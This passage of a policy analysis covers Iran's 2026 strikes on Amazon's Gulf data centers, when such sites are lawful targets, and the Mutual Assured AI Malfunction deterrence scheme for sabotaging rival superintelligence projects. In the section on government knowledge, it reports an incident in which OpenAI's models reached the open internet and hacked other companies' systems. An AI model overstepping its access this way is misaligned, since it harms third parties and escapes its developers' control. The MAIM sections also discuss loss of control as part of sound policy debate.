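| March 1 | Two AWS sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Support for enemy military and intelligence work | Amazon confirmed it |
| Early April | An Amazon site in Bahrain | Assassinations | Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company |
| July 18–24 | Two sites in Bahrain | Bombing of a nuclear plant; support for US forces | Satellite images |

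The April attack came one day after the Guards threatened American technology companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reported that the Guards said they had warned they would act if assassinations continued. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* also reported a hit on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

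Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. On July 21 the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. They called the attack a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. A conflict monitor recorded two hits on a site in Askar and one in Zallaq, according to ICT Business, and satellite images showed damage at both. Bahrain's main telecom operator runs the Askar site, which houses AWS equipment, so Iran hit a local company's property as well as Amazon's.

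The July strikes had no visible effect on AWS customers because AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since the spring. By July, Iran was hitting data centers at least partly in retaliation for attacks on Iran that had nothing to do with Amazon.

### What Washington, Amazon and the Gulf states did

No American official appears to have presented a military strike or a sanction as punishment for attacking Amazon. The anonymous White House official quoted in the spring had promised defense, not punishment. In July, US Central Command said its nightly strikes on Iran were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping, and that it was also hitting forces that had attacked American troops in Jordan (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, CNBC). When the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's site, American officials did not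 publicly confirm it (*IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*, BTW Media).

The United States openly bombed Iran over merchant ships, which are also commercial property. This suggests that private ownership was not what kept it from openly retaliating for the data center attacks. A more likely explanation is that a closed strait raises oil prices for everyone, whereas AWS customers could move elsewhere. The United States may also have punished Iran for the data center attacks without saying so, which would have done little to deter other countries.

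Amazon relied mainly on recovery. It warned that repairs would be "prolonged" and declined to discuss particular strikes. Its share price rose about 3 percent after the March attack, and Abuwasel cites analysts who expected customers to start paying for backups in several regions. The attacks may have increased demand for Amazon's services even though they damaged its buildings and equipment.

Bahrain's interior ministry said in April that crews were fighting a fire at a company's site after an Iranian strike but did not immediately name the company, according to Digi Bangla Tech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026). The UAE was preparing air defenses around a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*. Of these measures, only air defense could have made an attack less likely to succeed.

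### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict presumes that a building is civilian. Before striking a data center, an attacker needs good reason to believe both that the building makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from the building's nature, location, purpose or use, but American ownership alone does not count.

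Many data centers serve civilian and military customers at the same time. Under the dominant legal view, military use can make the whole building a military objective, as León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and must hit only the military servers if possible.

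The military advantage of striking a data center is difficult to judge because cloud customers can move their work elsewhere. UNIDIR argues that the assessment must ignore such backups. This favors the attacker, since a well-designed cloud would otherwise almost never qualify as a target. RUSI points out a more basic problem: an attacker often cannot know what it is hitting, because cloud companies do not publish their client lists or where they store each client's data.

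Iran's explanation that it struck to find out whether the enemy used a building counts against it, because it implies that Iran had not established this beforehand. RUSI also thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew. The July strikes are even harder to justify. The American bombing of a nuclear plant did not change how a data center in Askar was used, and destroying a site in a region that had been offline for months could have brought little military advantage.

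For AI developers, the most important question is whether training a model can make a site a lawful target. Anthropic built Claude partly with chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana, and the US military reportedly used Claude during its strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the answer depends on how the site is being used at the time of the strike. If it is training a model for use in military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects, it could be a lawful target. By this reasoning, past training would not be enough, so a site could gain or lose protection as its customers' work changed.

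Defending states must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control, and UNIDIR asks whether this might require them to keep military and civilian data centers physically separate. Microsoft already reserves two cloud regions, in Iowa and Virginia, for the Pentagon. Separation makes the reserved sites more clearly lawful targets, but it gives an enemy less excuse for bombing data centers that serve banks and hospitals.

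### Whether a declaration would have changed Iran's choice

The CSIS proposal to treat an attack on a critical company as an attack on the nation came after the March strikes, so Iran had not heard it. As noted earlier, it would probably have added little to the harm that Iran expected, because heavy bombing was already under way. To see when a declaration could work, let q₀ be the chance of heavy American strikes if Iran spares the data centers, and q₁ the chance if it attacks them. An attack is worthwhile when

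pG − c − (q₁ − q₀)L > 0

With the figures used earlier for a military response (p = 0.9, G = 100, c = 10 and L = 1,000), q₁ must exceed q₀ by more than 0.08 to deter the attack. In a quiet period with q₀ = 0.2, a declaration that raised q₁ to 0.3 would be enough. If q₀ is 0.95, as it may have been in March, no declaration can deter the attack, because q₁ cannot exceed 1.

The United States could instead have threatened something worse than it was already doing. But in April President Trump threatened Iran's power plants and bridges to make it reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Threatening the same targets to protect Amazon's data centers could have worked only if Iran had also been willing to reopen the strait, because otherwise sparing the data centers would not have saved its power plants.

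It is also unclear who ordered the March strikes. RUSI accepts that it may have been a junior commander, but considers this largely irrelevant to the strikes' strategic meaning. Who gave the order does matter for deterrence, however. American and Israeli forces had just killed Iran's supreme leader, and a threat to the country's leadership may have little influence on a local commander who expects to be bombed whatever he does.

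The July strikes provide a second test. With AWS already offline in Bahrain, Iran had much less to gain. If G was 20 and the other figures stayed the same, the attack was worth only 8 before extra punishment. Raising the chance of heavy strikes by one percentage point should then have deterred it, but Iran attacked anyway. Iran may have cared more about the symbolism than this estimate assumes, or concluded from events in the spring that the United States would not bomb harder in response to an attack on Amazon.

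The lulls in the fighting are more encouraging. There seem to have been no reported strikes on Amazon's sites between the ceasefire of early April and July 18, by which time the June ceasefire had collapsed. Iran may have held back for fear of restarting the war, or it may have had no reason to hit the data centers. A declaration would have had the best chance of deterring Iran during these lulls, because an attack would have risked ending the pause in the bombing.

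### How far the case applies to AI developers

The strikes came in wartime, so they probably understate what a threat could achieve in peacetime, because a country that is not already being bombed has much more to fear from a first American strike. Under MAIM, states would threaten in peacetime to sabotage a rival's AI project, but nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a particular project.

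The type of target has the opposite implication, because a training site is harder to replace than the cloud servers that Iran hit. It may therefore be worth more to an attacker and harder to protect by threats alone. Copies of the model stored elsewhere would preserve the training done so far but would not replace the machines.

The likelihood of retaliation also depends on where an attack lands. The strikes hit the UAE and Bahrain, which had to deal with the fires and had their own reasons to avoid a wider war. An attack on a laboratory in Texas would almost certainly bring American retaliation. Iran seems to recognize this difference, judging by a senior official's remarks about attacking the United States itself.

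### Rezaei's threat to AI data centers

Mohsen Rezaei runs Iran's Supreme National Security Council and once commanded the Revolutionary Guards. In a CNN interview that aired on November 30, he promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if President Trump restarted the war (Pleitgen, Salem and Otto, 2026, *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*). "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," he said (Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). Asked whether Iran would attack American territory, Rezaei answered that it did not need to, because data centers and oil companies important to the American economy were in Iran's own region (Ackerman, 2026, *Iran To Trump*).

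Iran had made similar threats before. Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) reported one from Rezaei on October 12. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* describes an early April video in which a military spokesman threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. He singled out Stargate UAE, the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Iran had not carried out that threat by April 6, according to The Next Web (2026), and a ceasefire followed within days.

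Rezaei's threat is easier to believe than an American promise to protect the companies, because Iran has already hit Amazon several times. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) gave the same reason in April for treating the threat to Stargate as more than rhetoric. It is less clear what would lead Iran to carry out Rezaei's threat. American forces were still carrying out limited strikes when he spoke, and Ackerman suspects he meant that a heavier campaign would be the trigger.

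The economic damage he predicted is much less believable. He said no American family's wealth would escape, but investors did not punish Amazon in March, and many of the sites he was threatening were still under construction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war*. Destroying an unfinished campus would waste a lot of money without interrupting anyone's service. Still, losing several large AI sites could frighten investors more than losing some ordinary servers did, because so much of the stock market's growth has come from technology companies.

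### Building AI data centers in the Gulf

Stargate UAE, the largest of the planned projects, would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. It falls under a partnership that the American and Emirati governments announced in 2025. It would be the biggest AI facility outside the United States, and The Next Web called it OpenAI's most significant planned computing expansion abroad. Amazon has also committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia.

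Cheap energy is one of the region's main attractions. If electricity cost three cents less per kilowatt-hour in the Gulf, a 1-gigawatt data center running constantly would save about $263 million a year. Press reports put the cost of OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion. For a data center that expensive, a 0.9 percent annual chance of total loss would cancel the saving. If an attack would destroy only a quarter of its value, the break-even chance would be 3.5 percent. After three rounds of attacks in 2026, the annual risk to a site that Iran has threatened by name looks higher than either figure.

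This calculation leaves out the Gulf's other advantages, such as abundant government funding and a position between Europe and Asia. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argued in May that Iran had wanted to create hesitation about the region's AI plans and had failed. Soliman was writing before the July strikes and Rezaei's threats. Even so, a developer that has already spent billions on a site may continue there even if it would no longer choose the same location.

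Gulf governments add to the risk by increasingly requiring companies to keep sensitive public data within the country, which may make it illegal for a customer to store a backup abroad. Abuwasel warned in March that such customers could lose their data permanently. Governments could reduce this danger cheaply by allowing encrypted copies in a friendly country. Estonia already keeps such copies in what it calls a data embassy.

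Operators may also find it harder to use the war as an excuse for failing to deliver. In 2017, Dubai's courts ruled against a charter airline that had canceled a flight because Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The company had signed the contract while the war was under way, so the courts treated the disruption as a foreseeable business risk. An Iranian strike would also be hard to call unforeseeable in a Gulf contract signed now. Abuwasel expects the courts to reason similarly about a bombed data center unless the contract assigns the risk to the customer.

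Air defenses would help, but the Gulf states have a limited supply of interceptors, and RUSI thinks using them up may have been one of Iran's aims. Interceptors used to protect a data center are not available for an airport or a desalination plant. After the July strikes, a defense technology executive advised companies to coordinate with the military for protection, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted*. This is reasonable advice about air defense, but if coordination also brings military computing work into a data center, Iran has a stronger legal argument for bombing the site.

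Developers can limit the damage by using Gulf sites to serve nearby customers and training their most advanced models elsewhere. They would lose some of the cheap energy, but an attack would interrupt a service that other sites could take over. Iran would also have less leverage from threatening a campus of replaceable servers than from threatening one that is training OpenAI's next model.

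## How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, at the time. The proposal relies on the possibility that a state might attack a data center to stop a company from finishing a particular model. Iran attacked data centers for a different reason, to put pressure on the United States in a war that had little to do with AI.

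MAIM is one part of a three-part strategy. The other two are keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and strengthening a country's own AI industry and supply chains. The strategy is meant as an alternative to a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would race ahead and then dictate terms to everyone else. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that nobody could keep such a project secret, because satellites would detect the enormous data center and people would notice that several hundred top researchers had disappeared.

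### Why states would hold back

The argument for MAIM begins with the claim that a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers other states whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A rival that kept control could use the system to invent weapons nobody else had. Hendrycks mentions technology for finding nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and much better missile defenses. A country facing these could no longer count on retaliating after a nuclear attack. If the rival lost control, even its allies would be in danger.

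*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the most likely route to superintelligence as an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that gains 100,000 AI researchers working at 100 times human speed. Their labor would equal that of 10 million people, or 50,000 times the company's original workforce. Progress would not speed up nearly that much, because experiments also need chips and time. A 2026 IFP report on automated AI research says full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. But it also cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation at about 2028, so governments can't treat it as a distant prospect.

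The next step in the argument is that other states would not wait to see what happened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Some critics doubt that governments would recognize the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their ordinary work. This is a good answer about preparation, but a weaker one about whether political leaders would decide to attack.

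Sabotage must also be feasible, and the paper argues that AI projects are easy to disable. Training the most capable models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most labs have weak security. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The Gulf strikes, in which a few drones crippled much of Amazon's regional service, support the claim that data centers are physically vulnerable.

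If this is right, a bid for superintelligence is a poor investment. The earlier attack condition can also describe the bid, with G as the value of superintelligence to the state, c as the cost of the project and p as its chance of success. With the invented figures G = 1,000, c = 100 and p = 0.5, the bid is worth pG − c, or 400. If rivals are 90 percent likely to disable the project, p falls to 0.05 and the bid is worth −50, so the state is better off not starting.

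This is mostly deterrence by denial, although the denial takes the form of an attack. Sabotage removes the gain, so the states making the threat don't have to punish anyone afterwards. But the result depends heavily on the size of the prize, G. If G is 10,000, the bid is still worth 400 even when sabotage is 90 percent likely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims and reviews the doubts about each.

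### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and his coauthors arrange the possible actions against an AI project as a ladder, from the least to the most severe.

The first step is espionage, in which a state finds out what its rival is building and how close the project is to success, without damaging anything. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. Overt cyberattacks come third and might shut down a data center by disrupting its power or cooling. The fourth step is physical attacks on data centers or the infrastructure that supplies them. In the most severe step, states could threaten things unrelated to AI, which would turn the dispute into a general conflict.

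*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes physical attack as the scheme's last resort. Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless" in Frazier's interview, because a state could achieve the same result with less violence.

Covert sabotage delays the project without causing a crisis, but if the developers blame their own software, nobody learns that a foreign government objected. An overt attack makes the objection clear. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, so that each step shows growing alarm and leaves the rival time to stop. They argue that this helps even against a rival determined to continue, because it must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it also refuses to negotiate or allow inspections, other states will have good evidence of its intentions.

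The upper rungs of the escalation ladder are still part of the American debate. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on what the United States could do if China were ahead in the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The options include bombing data centers and infiltrating and hacking the leading state's systems. Stokes suggests that infiltration and hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

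### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and his coauthors expect states to threaten sabotage with or without a plan. Most of their advice is about making the threats less likely to cause a war by accident.

| Measure | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Explain the ladder to rivals in advance | Keeps a limited attack from looking like the start of a war |
| Discuss red lines | Lets each side know which projects are at risk |
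| Spy more on rival projects | Detects a bid in time and avoids attacks based on rumor |
| Prepare cyberattacks on AI projects | Gives leaders an alternative to bombing |
| Build large data centers far from cities | Protects civilians if an attack comes |
| Allow inspections | Separates dangerous projects from ordinary AI services |
| Keep AI chips from rogue actors | Limits the standoff to governments that others can deter |
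| Avoid extreme protection of AI projects | Leaves each side able to stop the other |

The last measure has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for developers to protect their models from theft, which is hard to do while staying open to sabotage.

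The main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified if this were happening in a rival state. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not deter anyone, but they do not think a red line has to be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could draw a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

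Inspections are the most ambitious measure. A government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors read its companies' code, so *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an AI could examine a site and report only whether it was following the rules. Inspections would be especially useful to companies because the same data center can train a new model and answer customers' questions, and a rival that relied on spies alone might disrupt both.

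The standoff is supposed to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will prevent dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on verifiable restrictions. Hendrycks could imagine states permitting superintelligence much later, if several of them oversaw the project and shared the benefits.

### A forecast and a policy

The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It also claims that they should accept the standoff and manage it with the measures above, which needs different evidence from the first claim.

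Data centers are vulnerable and foreign intelligence services target AI companies, so states probably have the means of sabotage. The evidence that they intend to use those means against a bid for superintelligence is much weaker. No major power is known to have publicly made such a threat, and Iran's threats against data centers had other aims. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he was not saying China talked about AI in this way. The claim that "MAIM already exists" is therefore too strong, though the vulnerability exists now and the motive may follow as AI improves.

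The authors say they are describing how states are likely to behave, not advocating attacks. But CAIS AF, an advocacy group allied with Hendrycks's center, urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action" and also asked the Trump administration to develop offensive cyber capabilities that could credibly deter rivals from high-risk AI projects. A government cannot make such a threat credible without preparing to carry it out, so the policy is closer to advocating attacks than the disclaimer suggests.

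Someone could accept the forecast of sabotage and still reject much of the policy. If sabotage is likely anyway, agreed red lines and remote data centers are sensible precautions even for a government that would never order an attack. The case for preparing more cyberattacks is weaker, because preparing them could help create the hostility the paper predicts. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the tension comes from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. They are right that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race, but open preparations for sabotage could still add to the danger.

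### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The acronym MAIM echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other would devastate it in return. Hendrycks says he meant the echo mainly as an allusion, and he and Khoja object to judging MAIM by whether it works the same way.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens whole populations, while MAIM threatens the machines, software and money behind a single AI project. A leader can order the sabotage of a data center without killing millions of people, so the threat is easier to believe. It is also easier to defy, because the targeted country would survive the attack. MAIM becomes more like MAD at the top of its escalation ladder, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI.

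Under MAIM, states sabotage a rival's AI project before it gains the capability they fear, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. One advantage is that deterrence doesn't depend on proving who was responsible, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur. The disadvantage is that leaders must act on a forecast. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. An approaching intelligence recursion is much harder to recognize.

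The damage is also easier to reverse. A developer can replace chips and restore a model from a backup, so sabotage usually only delays a project. If each attack sets the project back three months, the rival has to attack every three months to keep it from advancing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists whether repeated sabotage is viable among the open questions about such a regime.

The Allied campaign against German nuclear research worked, but it shows how repeated sabotage can escalate. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos sent from Britain destroyed the heavy-water equipment at a plant in occupied Norway. Production resumed within months, so American bombers attacked the plant that November. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, with civilians on board.

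### Companies as the target of threats between states

The plant belonged to a commercial company, Norsk Hydro, so sabotaging private property to stop a government is not new. But the German occupation authorities controlled what the plant did with its heavy water, whereas an American AI developer mostly makes its own decisions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks what precedents exist for sabotaging private projects outside wartime. Stuxnet is not such a precedent, because it hit a government's centrifuges.

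MIRI breaks deterrence down into a deterrer, a party it wants to deter, a red line and a threat. When an AI project is private, a rival state threatens the government, but a company decides whether to cross the red line. The threat can work by persuading the government to restrain the company, or by making the company fear for its own investment.

The threat of sabotage may not be enough to deter a company. Suppose a project costs $5 billion, would earn the company $100 billion if it succeeded, and has a 50 percent chance of success without interference. If rivals are 80 percent likely to disable it, its chance of success falls to 10 percent. The company's expected revenue is still $10 billion, twice the project's cost, so it goes ahead. But if the sabotage would also do $20 billion of damage to the rest of the country, the expected damage is $16 billion, and the government has good reason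 to stop the project.

Hendrycks does not expect companies to stop voluntarily. He told Frazier that competition largely determines what they do, whatever their leaders' personalities, and that people worried about AI should put pressure on governments instead. The scheme therefore depends on a government knowing what its developers are doing and being able to restrain them.

#### What the government knows

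American law requires AI companies to share little of this knowledge with the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two months later Hendrycks said that China probably had more insight into American AI companies than the US government did. CAIS AF, which supports the scheme, asked the administration for stronger reporting requirements.

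IFP lists the information an outsider would need to follow the automation of AI research, such as how much work a company delegates to AI and how far its internal models exceed its public ones. In 2026, companies still disclosed most of it voluntarily or not at all. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but not to make disclosures specific to automated research. According to IFP, neither law would have made OpenAI disclose the July 2026 incident in which its models gained access to the open internet and hacked other companies' systems.

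Congress has begun to consider stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal models, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to MAIM's red line because it would cover an internal model that had demonstrated, unprompted, an ability to materially accelerate AI research. Because of voluntary testing, the government probably knows more than it did when Hendrycks spoke. But a company could pass a test of one model while starting a more dangerous project with another.

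#### Whether the government can stop a project

*Superintelligence Strategy* favors light-touch legislation over nationalizing AI companies, which fits its aim of keeping the American industry competitive. But Mutual Assured AI Malfunction may require a government to halt a particular project within weeks, and the paper does not fully explain how light regulation would give a government that power.

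The US government has more influence over developers in practice than it has by statute, as the withdrawal of Mythos showed. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic limits on automated research, without any new technology. It also finds that the government lacks the institutions to follow this research closely and organize a response, and that the government and companies have not agreed on guidelines for an explosive growth in capabilities. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Their letter is a sign that many people inside the companies don't expect them to pace development on their own.

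#### A company that nears the red line alone

Suppose an American developer lets thousands of copies of its best model design the next one and does not tell the US government. Chinese intelligence finds out, and the Chinese government complains to US officials, who truthfully say they know of no such project. The Chinese government may well conclude that they are lying, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a government is hiding a company's project or does not know about it.

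If China then sabotages the project covertly, the developer may think it has a software problem and start again, and the White House never learns that a foreign state objects. If China attacks openly, the company calls the FBI, and American officials see a foreign power attacking an American company. They may feel they have to retaliate for an attack on a project they never approved and might have stopped themselves. Harding's proposed declaration would make this worse by committing them to decisive force. China would also need to watch several American developers, since disabling one project would leave the others running and perhaps help them catch up.

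China's legal case would also be weak, because training a model is not an armed attack, and a private company's research is not normally an act of its government unless the government directs it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is a form of self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, but even then it would be hard to describe a company that hopes to sell software as a state seeking to dominate the world.

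A better prepared government could handle the same case. If developers had to report before they automated research on this scale, Washington would know about the project before Beijing complained. A direct line to Beijing would let Washington explain that the project was private, and a legal power to suspend training would let it prove that it was serious about stopping the project. Inspectors could then confirm that the work had stopped.

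Time may be the main difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while one of their critics thinks it could take days to weeks. A government that already had these powers could probably act within months, but one that had to pass a law first might need more than a year.

### Which parts the scheme reverses

MAIM reverses three parts of the cyber division of labor. Part 2 limits the government mostly to voluntary help, but under MAIM the government has to monitor its own developers and sometimes stop them. Part 5 has states judge incidents by their effects, but under MAIM they are meant to respond to a project before it has had any effects, and to discuss beforehand what they might do. Part 6 punishes spying, but under MAIM some spying helps keep the peace, because a state that cannot see a rival's project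 may assume the worst and attack it. Stealing the weights would still be an offense, but a spy who can observe the project from inside the lab may also be able to steal them.

Part 4 is mostly unnecessary, since the deterrent does not depend on anyone naming the saboteur. Part 1 still applies in a weaker form. Companies still pay for their own security, but the level of protection is no longer only a business decision, because making a project impossible to sabotage could alarm other states.

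The state keeps its monopoly on force under part 3, but it uses force before an attack instead of in response to one. The other proposals are meant to make pG − c − qL negative for anyone who attacks an AI developer. MAIM works only if the sum stays positive for a rival that sees a project cross the red line, because otherwise the threat of sabotage is not credible. The state may therefore have to leave some attacks on its own AI companies unpunished, since by promising to punish them all it would be trying to remove the threat that is supposed to restrain those companies.

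## Whether threats of sabotage would deter a rival's AI project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can deter a bid for superintelligence only if a state would really attack a rival's project because of a forecast, and if the rival believes that it would. The earlier attack condition can describe this decision with one change. The saboteur gains by avoiding harm, but it avoids nothing if the project was harmless. If D is the harm of falling under the rival's power, and r is the chance that the project would lead to this, sabotage is worthwhile when

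prD − c − qL > 0

where p is the chance that the attack stops the project, c its cost, q the chance of retaliation and L the damage that retaliation would do. Doubts about visibility, red lines and the value of superintelligence mostly concern r, while doubts about escalation concern q and L.

### Seeing progress inside a private lab

A state can sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence only if it detects the bid. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that the United States and China can see each other's progress well enough. The MAIM proposal relies heavily on computing power, chips and data centers as signs of progress, since these are hard to hide. Arnold replies that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and that these don't show up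 in satellite photographs.

His main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and hardware than leading American models needed, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Their surprise is good evidence that a government can misjudge a foreign lab, but weaker evidence that a lab could reach superintelligence unnoticed, because R1 brought DeepSeek close to its American rivals but not ahead of them.

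If visibility is poor, American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a real bid that relied on a new model design. Arnold thinks either mistake could be disastrous.

False alarms could outnumber real ones even if the spies are good at their jobs. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are real bids, and that the spies correctly flag 90 percent of those but also flag 10 percent of the harmless projects. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32 percent of their alarms would be right. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of labs. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States working on the most advanced models. If each has a 10 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 72 percent.

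A spy inside the lab could see the algorithms. Arnold thinks this kind of spying is easier for China, because American labs are poorly secured and Chinese companies have to help their government when it asks, although Americans can learn something from China's openly released models. But a spy who can see an algorithm can also copy it, and the victim cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false reports that its research is going badly.

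Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race would have this problem. That means MAIM does not cause it, but does not show that threats would work despite it. Their better answer is verification, which could include chips that report their location and AI systems that inspect data centers. They argue that states won't accept such intrusions without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. Arnold responds that the tools for AI-assisted verification do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

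Arnold's objection holds for a standoff that relies on satellites and chip counts. It is weaker if spies have good access or inspectors are already in place. Its strength also depends on how fast AI would progress. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which would leave no time to confirm an alarm. Oscar Delaney, in a paper for IAPS, considers a sudden jump unlikely because AI progress has been fairly steady, and expects that a takeoff over months or years would give China time to notice. Nobody has yet seen fully automated AI research run for long enough to settle this.

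### What would trigger an attack

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research, as the main red line. A company could technically avoid crossing it by having an employee approve each new design without reading it. The government making the threat therefore needs a threshold it can measure, and each obvious candidate has a weakness.

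| Possible trigger | How a rival could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at one site | Satellites and supply records | Ordinary AI services need chips too |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Spies or inspectors inside the company | The share can rise gradually |
| Score on a test of AI research ability | Shared results or a stolen model | The company can hide or lower its score |
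| A company's claim to have AGI | Public statements | Companies define it differently |

The second comes closest to what the authors want to prevent. IAPS warns, however, that the United States could use "salami-slicing" tactics, increasing its computing power and training runs so gradually that no single step seems worth a crisis. The same could happen with automation. If AI did its share of the research almost instantly, the remaining human work would set the pace. Research would be 10 times faster with 90 percent of the work automated, 20 times faster with 95 percent and 50 times faster with 98 percent. Automating the last eight percentage points would therefore make research five times faster. A red line at full automation would come after most of the danger had built up.

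Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can work without an exact threshold. IAPS gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would be shot down.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to laws that use vague words such as "reasonable." This comparison is less convincing. A vague law works because courts decide what it means and people can learn from their decisions. No court would decide whether an American lab had crossed a Chinese red line. The two governments might learn from each other's reactions, but only through crises.

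It is also unclear who would agree on a red line. The MAIM proposal calls for several governments to discuss it, although any state could announce one alone. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. One suggested alternative is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. This distinction would help more with weapons than with a recursion, because the same automated researchers could improve either a civilian product or a weapon.

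MAIM can work without precise red lines, but gradual progress is still a problem. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that verification would let states set earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. This is sensible, although earlier red lines would also forbid more research that turns out to be harmless.

### Risking war over a forecast

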